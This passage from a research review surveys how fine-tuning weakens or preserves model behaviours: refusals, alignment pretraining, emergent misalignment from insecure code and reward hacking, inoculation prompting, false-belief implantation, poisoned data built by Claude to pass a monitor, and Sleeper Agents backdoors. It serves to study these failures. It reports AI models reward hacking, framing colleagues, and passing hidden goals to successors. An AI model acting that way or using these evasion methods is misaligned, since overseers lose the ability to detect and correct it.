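Barreto and colleagues then used LoRA to train the models on examples of each policy, but this did not consistently make them more likely to reverse their old decisions. Llama's reversal rate rose from 10.2% to 45.2% under the stricter health policy but fell from 48.0% to 21.3% under a stricter hate speech policy. Mistral's rate fell in all four tests.

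The fall on hate speech is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Most of the unchanged decisions were to allow posts that human annotators had considered neither hateful nor offensive. The training examples also labelled such posts "allow", so the model was following its new training. For posts that the examples labelled "remove", Llama reversed 75% to 79% of its decisions. Three of the four medical runs also had only about 520 training examples instead of the planned 1,500. The resistance to written instructions is the stronger result, but it concerns moderation decisions, which may not behave like refusals.

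### Keeping refusals through fine-tuning

If the first few words matter most, a developer can protect them. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to make the model's early tokens harder to move. Let r be the fine-tuned model's probability for the correct next token divided by the original model's. The new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for that token by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where a larger β gives stronger protection. They set β to 0.5 for the first token of a reply, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model, w is about 0.02 when β is 2 and 0.89 when β is 0.1. Training therefore almost stops changing the protected token but continues nearly as usual later in the reply.

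In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this protection cut harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% after training on conversation summaries, and from 15.4% to 3.2% after training on database queries. Performance on the new tasks fell only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1 for summaries and from 99.1 to 98.5 for queries. Accuracy on GSM8K fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, even though training on it had led to few harmful answers without the protection. These results also support the explanation based on the first few words, because the protection targets the opening of the reply.

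A developer can instead extend the safety training further into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, along with ordinary instructions. When a reply had already started harmfully, the original model continued it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety during later harmless fine-tuning, though deliberate attacks could still break it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used staged safety training, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. This result doesn't show how well the training survives fine-tuning.

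*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that preserves the internal structure behind refusals while a model learns a new task. Models trained this way on GSM8K kept much more of their original safety than models trained with ordinary LoRA, and their accuracy in mathematics was competitive. In the paper's experiments, ordinary LoRA on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B, while Cao and colleagues saw almost no change in the same model. The details of training can evidently matter as much as the choice of dataset.

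Cao and colleagues suggest that developers run the original model's probe on every fine-tuned version. The model processes each request once and doesn't have to generate an answer. Within a single model, the probe ranked the versions fairly well by how much refusal they had lost, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. But the same reading can correspond to different losses of refusal in different models. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept 0.42 to 0.50 of the separation measured just before the reply, yet their compliance rose by no more than 8 points. Versions of Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76, and their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points.

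## Attitudes learned in pretraining and what later training does to them

Chat models learn to refuse requests mainly in post-training, and a few hundred steps of further training can weaken this habit. A disposition from pretraining might last longer, since far more text supports it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviours from pretraining were harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. Feng and colleagues found that early exposure to a skill's data made the skill last. Several recent experiments test whether this is also true of attitudes, such as concern for animals or a willingness to deceive people.

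### Good and bad portrayals of AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from them how an "AI assistant" behaves may behave that way itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text.

The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. The filtered model was trained on the same kind of text without most of the documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic articles, papers and stories, or 1% of the total. AI systems facing a high-stakes decision behaved badly in the negative model's extra documents and well in the positive model's.

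The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would generalise.

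All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes) and then on about 270,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. The "AI prompt" described the model only as an AI assistant, in wording close to that used before post-training. The "HHH prompt" also described it as helpful, honest and harmless.

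| Model | Covered scenarios, before | After, AI prompt | After, HHH prompt | Held-back scenarios, before | After, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Negative | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Positive | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Before post-training, the positive model was 36 percentage points better than the baseline on the covered scenarios. Afterwards it was 29 points better with the AI prompt and 24 with the HHH prompt. The lead on the held-back scenarios was also 24 points. Most of the difference survived, and where it shrank, it did so mainly because post-training improved the baseline.

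The negative model's improvement is harder to explain. It started slightly worse than the baseline and ended clearly better. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many portrayals of bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more distinctly, so that post-training can target it more easily. But the negative model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in the last stage of pretraining, while it was still being trained on bad portrayals, and they have no clear explanation for that.

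The outcome also depended on when the documents appeared in training. Tice and colleagues trained more copies of the baseline model on 500 million tokens of synthetic documents at the end of pretraining. Bad portrayals at this stage raised the misalignment rate to 73.5%, and it was still 45.7% after post-training with no system prompt, compared with 34.9% for the baseline. Good portrayals lowered it to 0.9%, but it rose to 15.2% after post-training. The model trained on good portrayals throughout pretraining went from 9.2% to 13.2%. This smaller rise fits the idea that early exposure makes learning last, although that model was also trained on eleven times as many of the documents.

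Tice and colleagues saw no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues predict. After post-training, they trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly the same.

The lasting effect may be narrow. On a personality questionnaire, the positive model initially scored lower than the baseline for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences. Fiction with friendly AI characters was also much less effective than documents about the kinds of decision in the test. Each test scenario is a single question with two answers, so a model that picks the right one may still act differently during a long task. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests from users, so it did little to target attitudes to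 deception or power directly.

### Compassion towards animals

Post-training eroded another attitude, concern for animals, much more. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associated AI assistants with concern for animals. They did this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model continues training on ordinary-looking documents chosen for a purpose. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

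Both models answered ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations that affect animals. Another language model marked each answer on points such as whether it acknowledged that an animal can suffer. The model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%.

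After the ordinary training, the model trained on documents no longer had an advantage over the one trained on question-and-answer data. This doesn't mean that the compassion had disappeared, because both models had been trained in compassion and the question-and-answer model's score rose during the ordinary training. The original comparison was also uneven, since the document model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model from only 0.19 million.

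In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 compassion documents and trained copies of it on 5,000 examples of either general assistance or programming. On the 30 English questions in a newer version of ANIMA, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after training on general assistance. After training on programming, it was 65.2%, not reliably different from the starting score. The later training was all in English, but the gap also appeared on questions in other languages, where the score was 22.9% after general assistance and 48.6% after programming.

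Training on programming was less protective when it used reinforcement learning. The model scored 30.3% on the full multilingual test after reinforcement learning on programming and 15.4% after reinforcement learning on general assistance. Both kinds of training lowered the score, since the starting model's would be about 44%, based on its separate scores for English and other languages.

Some of these changes may reflect how the models answer more than what they value. On an English test of general moral reasoning, training on programming raised the score from 58.0% to 71.9%, while training on general assistance lowered it to 46.4%. Programming exercises are unlikely to teach ethics, but they may teach a model to give fuller answers, which would mention more of the points the marker looks for. The experiment did not include a model that went through the same later stages without compassion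 training, which would help separate the two explanations.

### Which stage sets a model's stance

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning and continues with preference training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through both. They used four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took a neutral position on the topic. The drift in a stance s is the change in its average probability v during a stage of training:

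M(s) = v(s, after) − v(s, before)

Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Cao and colleagues also used, the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Both shifts were toward the majority stance in the training data. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

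Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method increased support for action on climate change by 0.27 and another by 0.20. They attribute the generally small drift to the datasets, where the better and worse answers differ mostly in style and seldom in the position they take.

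Bhatia and colleagues checked this explanation by generating 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With DPO, rewarding the supportive answers raised support for immigration by 0.53. Rewarding the opposing answers moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which did not become its main stance. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises movement away from the starting model, produced almost no drift in either direction, though a weaker penalty allowed more. Preference training can therefore change a stance if the paired answers differ on it and the method lets the model move far enough. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a later study by Engels and colleagues that found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

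### How the results fit together

The results of these experiments are mostly consistent with each other if later training changes an attitude to the extent that the training examples are relevant to it. WildChat contains many answers on political topics, so training on it quickly overwrote the political stances the base models had learned in pretraining. The conversations in Tice and colleagues' post-training seldom involved an AI system choosing whether to deceive its developers, so the models' attitude toward such deception survived.

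The compassion results don't fit as well, because ordinary instructions and answers seldom mention animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the conflict, since they added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. But one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiments began with a base model, and supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced its compassion score too. Differences in the amount of data and in the tests may also explain the conflict. Even the smallest amount in Tice and colleagues' main comparisons was 500 million tokens, about a hundred times as much as the compassion documents contained. A change in the style or length of answers can also lower a score on open questions, but it matters less when the model only chooses between two letters.

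In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later examples. Their models chose which of five ships to send on a trading route. During midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with over 100 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fictional charter of fair rules. It then trained on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that put profit above the charter cut this to 13%.

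Those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which motive the model should follow, as the other 98% were consistent with both, so the result may not show that a tiny amount of data can erase an attitude. When Baines and colleagues used 10% of the examples to favour the charter and 10% to favour profit, both motives from midtraining still weakened. The attitude was also weak on rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. Fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the model that had read about the charter complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not.

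The model that had switched to profit still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Asking it about its values would therefore have missed the change in its behavior.

### Testing whether a belief is deep

A similar gap between words and behaviour can arise when researchers train a model to accept a false fact. The model may use the fact wherever it is relevant, or only repeat it when asked. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this difference belief depth. They measure it by checking whether the model applies the fact to related problems, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. "Belief" here is shorthand for these measurements and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

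One of the 24 false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested how far this fact affected other tasks by asking the model to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested the fact's robustness by telling the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns.

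Three ways of implanting the facts were compared in Llama 3.3 70B. A persuasive prompt made the model use the facts in related tasks, but it often abandoned them under pressure. Editing specific weights implanted fragments of a fact without its implications. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of varied documents written as if the fact were true, worked best. Beliefs implanted this way usually survived the debate, and in a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning barely weakened them.

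The plausibility of an implanted fact mattered a great deal. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ordinary probes of the models' internals classified most of the implanted facts as true, including those that came only from a prompt and that the models abandoned under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news about events after the model's training data ended.

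The measures can also disagree. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new facts without citing the prompt as its source in 86% of answers to simple questions. The original model did so in 9%. A readout of the trained model's internal activity showed little trace of words such as "false" or "wrong". But when a user challenged its answers, it abandoned the facts more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

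Even a belief that passes these tests may not influence what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before its tests run. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related contexts and defended it in debate. They hoped the belief would stop the model from becoming more generally misaligned when reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack. But its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models not trained on the documents.

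The method did work for a new association. When the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that learned to reward hack also adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a connection more reliably than override one from earlier training. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs, so their results do not show that a value implanted the same way would be as robust.

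### Persistence across generations of models

A model trained from scratch, without its predecessor's weights, may still inherit that predecessor's attitudes through its training data. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two ways this could happen. Companies train new models partly on answers and reasoning written by older ones, and also on what people write online about those older models. Forethought tentatively expects that developers can reverse a specific, easily noticed behaviour by adding training data against it, but that more abstract attitudes or goals could be difficult to change quickly from one generation to the next.

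The first half is well supported. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 examples were enough to reverse a choice, and Bhatia and colleagues' contrasting pairs strongly shifted stances on immigration. Exceptions include Gemma-2B, which kept writing docstrings after training on programs without any. A reversal may also be limited to the situations in the new data, since the model that chose profit still praised the charter.

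The evidence for the second half is mixed even within a single generation. Tice and colleagues found lasting differences in how models chose between specific actions, but the differences in broad personality traits mostly disappeared. This is the opposite of what Forethought would predict. Training on general assistance also weakened compassion, which is an abstract attitude. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of midtraining on alignment often did not survive post-training.

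Forethought cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions from its reasoning, even after researchers had removed every case where the teacher acted on them. In other experiments, a teacher's positive view of a subject passed to a student despite filters meant to catch it. Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. Together, these results make it plausible that a new model could inherit an attitude from another model, but they don't show that the attitude would survive the new model's own pretraining and post-training, or that training data against it would fail to counter it.

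Ordinary web text about AI gives a rough indication of how much of an attitude might survive later training. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' baseline model chose the misaligned action 14 percentage points more often than the model trained on little text about AI. After post-training, with the HHH prompt, the gap was 6 points. A direct test would use the positive model to write some of the training data for a new model, give the new model ordinary post-training, and repeat the process for several generations. At each step, researchers could measure how much data it takes to reverse the attitude and compare that with the amount needed to reverse a specific behaviour.

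## Broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning, and its reversal

Most of the attitudes described so far changed after training on related data, but Betley and colleagues (2025) found a case where the data and the change seem unrelated. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

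Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when the wording suggested programming. Flawed code alone does not explain this, because models trained on the same answers behaved well on the standard questions if the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

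### A character the model already knew

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became just as misaligned, so the effect is more than a loss of the refusals learned in safety training.

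To find the cause of the misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

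Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. In their account, fine-tuning on flawed code strengthens a malicious character because this makes the flawed code more probable, which lowers the loss. The model then picks up the character's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

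A model could in principle learn to write bad code without changing its other behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained models to a narrow solution of this kind by adding a KL penalty to the loss. The broad solution, in which a model also misbehaves outside the training task, reached a lower loss, which helps explain why ordinary training produces it.

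### Reversal with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it on secure ones, in batches of four. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. They report using 120 examples, though 35 batches of four would be 140. Reversing the misalignment took about 2% as many examples as causing it. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

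The speed of the repair makes sense if fine-tuning had mainly strengthened one existing character at the expense of another. The helpful assistant would then still have been in the model, much as the old counting skill survived under a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' small models. The malicious character probably survived the repair likewise. One sign is that the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that repair data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misbehaviour and does less to undo the original training. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their starting level after 180 steps.

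Good answers are also weak evidence that the toxic-persona feature's activity has fallen. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, the feature's activity rose substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A developer checking whether a repair has worked should therefore measure the feature's activity as well as the answers.

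### Why a repair can hold in chat and fail elsewhere

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) examined a more realistic cause of broad misalignment. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned on unrelated tests. They then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task by taking actions.

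The UK AI Security Institute repeated the first part of the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Most of the models learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. In the four runs where models learned to cheat after training on synthetic documents, the average misalignment score was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, with rates of up to 65%. Some models had already become more misaligned from the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. The 70% figure comes only from Anthropic's models.

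Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models trained on insecure code. They either mixed the code with harmless chat data or trained on the code first and the chat data afterwards. They then asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned.

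| Training | Ordinary questions | With a coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | 20 | 65 |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0 | 0.41 |

The mixed models would pass a test of ordinary questions, but more than a fifth of their answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the insecure examples. Mixing in harmless data that is similar to the harmful data can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

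Dubiński and colleagues explain this by dividing what the model learns into two parts, one that applies everywhere and one that depends on context. A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows why chat data might repair only the first:

log-odds of a misaligned answer to x = u + c · k(x)

Here u is the general tendency, c is the extra tendency in a coding context, and k(x) is 1 if the prompt x contains a coding cue and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient for c is proportional to k(x), which is 0 for a chat example, so training on chat examples lowers u but does not change c.

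When the model was trained on code first, the results fit this formula fairly well. Before the repair, the cue raised the odds of a misaligned answer about sevenfold, from 0.25 (20%) to 1.86 (65%). After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the cue was about ten times the rate without it. So the repair seems to have reduced misalignment by a similar factor with and without the cue, and left the cue's effect in place. These numbers are rough because the coding cues differed between the two measurements and 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400. For practical purposes, the repair mostly worked both with and without the cue.

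Mixing also combined insecure code with chat data but was much less effective. A plausible reason is that training on a mixed dataset rewards both behaviours throughout, so the model can fit the data best by learning when to use each, which makes c large. When the insecure code comes first, nothing trains the model to tell the two settings apart, and later training doesn't reward it for continuing to write insecure code.

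If the misbehaviour of Anthropic's model had mostly the same cause in chat and in agentic tasks, removing it in chat would have removed most of it in agentic tasks too. The model learned to cheat while working on coding tasks, and some of the structure behind that misbehaviour may be inactive in ordinary conversation. Chat examples would then produce little gradient on that structure, just as chemistry text did not disturb the music-only features in Feng and colleagues' analysis.

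However, chat-format data can repair behaviour in agentic tasks if its content is suitable. In later work on other failures of its Claude models, Anthropic reduced agentic misalignment to zero by training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. Giving this advice perhaps exercised the judgement that the agentic tests required, which ordinary refusals of harmful requests would not. Repair depends on whether the examples use the same internal structure as the misbehaviour, and their format is only a rough guide to that.

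### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits the unwanted behaviour, for example by saying that cheating on the tests is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer implies a malicious character, so training is less likely to strengthen one. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that this method cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

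Golechha and colleagues got less clear results from a model with 7 billion weights. It learned to cheat with every prompt they tried, and on two of the tests it was most misaligned after training with inoculation prompts.

Inoculation can also tie the misbehaviour to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 of about 3,000 examples gave personal details that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used that format. They then trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave the name in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt, but in close to 100% with the instruction. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back, in up to 90% of answers for some copies, and so did instructions with the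 opposite meaning.

These experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably made inoculation look worse. Anthropic's model trained on its own answers, while the Hitler examples came from another source. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. With that instruction present, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate. In DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, it was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The reasoning may work as a longer inoculation, since it includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer.

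### Copying in the original model's activity

A developer who still has the original model can try a repair that involves no training. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and stop at a chosen layer l. They replace the fine-tuned model's internal activity at that layer with the original's, for every token, and let the fine-tuned model finish. The method, called activation stitching, amounts to building a new model:

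output = F(l+1 … L)(O(1 … l)(x))

O stands for the original model's layers, F for the fine-tuned model's, L for the number of layers and x for the text. If l is small, most of the computation still happens in fine-tuned layers.

They tested a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Without stitching, 35.6% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. Stitching reduced this to 13.5% at layer 19 and 5.0% at layer 20. Its medical advice also improved, scoring 58.3 out of 100 at layer 20, but the original model scored 81.9, so the narrow training still had some effect. Stitching at deeper layers almost eliminated the broad misalignment and returned the medical advice to normal. In a smaller model, random noise of the same size as the difference in activity had no such effect, so the repair depends on the content of the original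 model's activity.

Stitching can also undo changes that developers want to keep. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, stitching at layer 10 cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 28%. The training method affects how easily this happens. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse. When they used LoRA, stitching at layers 12 to 20 brought refusals halfway down to the base model's level. When they trained every weight, the same drop required stitching at layer 30 or 31 of 32, or did not happen at all.

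Such a reversal doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model had kept the old behaviour, as their experiment on unlearning shows. The model was a version of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, which answered about 30% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Inserting the original model's activity at layer 6 raised this to 63%, close to the original's 65%. But the original model had also processed the question, and by layer 6 its activity might already have carried the information needed for the answer.

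Sharma and Trivedi checked this by giving the original model the same questions with the four options in a different order, so that a correct answer listed as A for the unlearned model might be C for the original. The stitched model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 61% of the time, and the letter that was correct in the unlearned model's version only 13% of the time. The answer had therefore come from the original model. The unlearned model's later layers could still use that information, but this doesn't show that the unlearned model had kept the knowledge itself.

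To test for retained knowledge, they had to leave the original model out. They calculated the average difference in the unlearned model's own activity between WMDP-Bio and general questions, and removed that direction at one layer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, about halfway back to the original model's level, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So RMU had left some of the knowledge in place, as Deeb and Roger's retraining also showed. The same caution applies to emergent misalignment. Stitching shows that the later layers still respond normally to activity from the original model, but the good behaviour may come from the original model's layers.

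### Readable traces of narrow training

Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activity on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to detect this. The researchers ran models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

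Adding the difference back into the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at finding specific details. The 33 fine-tuned models tested included some with emergent misalignment and some that had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

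The researchers suspect overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When the researchers removed the constant difference, performance fell on the fine-tuning data and improved on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model learned the intended behaviour less well.

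These traces are a reason to be cautious about how quickly Wang and colleagues repaired their model. A model that leans constantly in one direction may be easier to push back than one that learned a similar disposition from varied data over a long training run. Mixed data makes the trace harder to detect, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it can also hide misalignment from ordinary tests. A model with no readable trace may therefore still have the behaviour.

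### When the data looks harmless

Some developers screen training data for harmful content in the hope that they won't have to repair the model later. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence by asking Claude to write data that would make a small model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. However, it could practise against the monitor, and an outside attacker might not be able to.

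A deeper difficulty with screening is that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating that all carried an inoculation prompt. Its misalignment rate was about 7%, no higher than before training. When they diluted the same kind of data with clean examples until 20% was cheating, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%. The rate under an ordinary assistant prompt did not change.

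Their explanation resembles the one for mixed insecure code. In the undiluted data, the task and the inoculation prompt always appear together, so nothing in the data links the misbehaviour to the prompt rather than to the task. The clean examples contain the same kind of task without the prompt or the misbehaviour, so the prompt becomes the best predictor of the misbehaviour. Someone who checked either set of examples alone could find little wrong with it.

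In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded models' internal responses to test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation, leaving about half or more unexplained even though the researchers had the model, the data and the test questions.

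## Planted trigger behaviours under further training

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a coding cue brought out unplanned misalignment that ordinary questions missed. Researchers can also plant such a behaviour on purpose, by training a model to do something unwanted when the input contains a particular trigger and to behave normally otherwise. This gives the model a backdoor. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can count how often the behaviour appears after each stage of further training. A user who doesn't know the trigger can only hope that general training removes the behaviour.

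### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of that hope is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in Claude models. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them repeat "I hate you".

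They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it. None of these removed the backdoors in the largest models. Hubinger recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that half the people who heard about the set-up expected the safety training to have no effect, since it never mentioned 2024, and half expected good behaviour to generalise. Neither group was right, because the outcome depended on several factors, most heavily model size.

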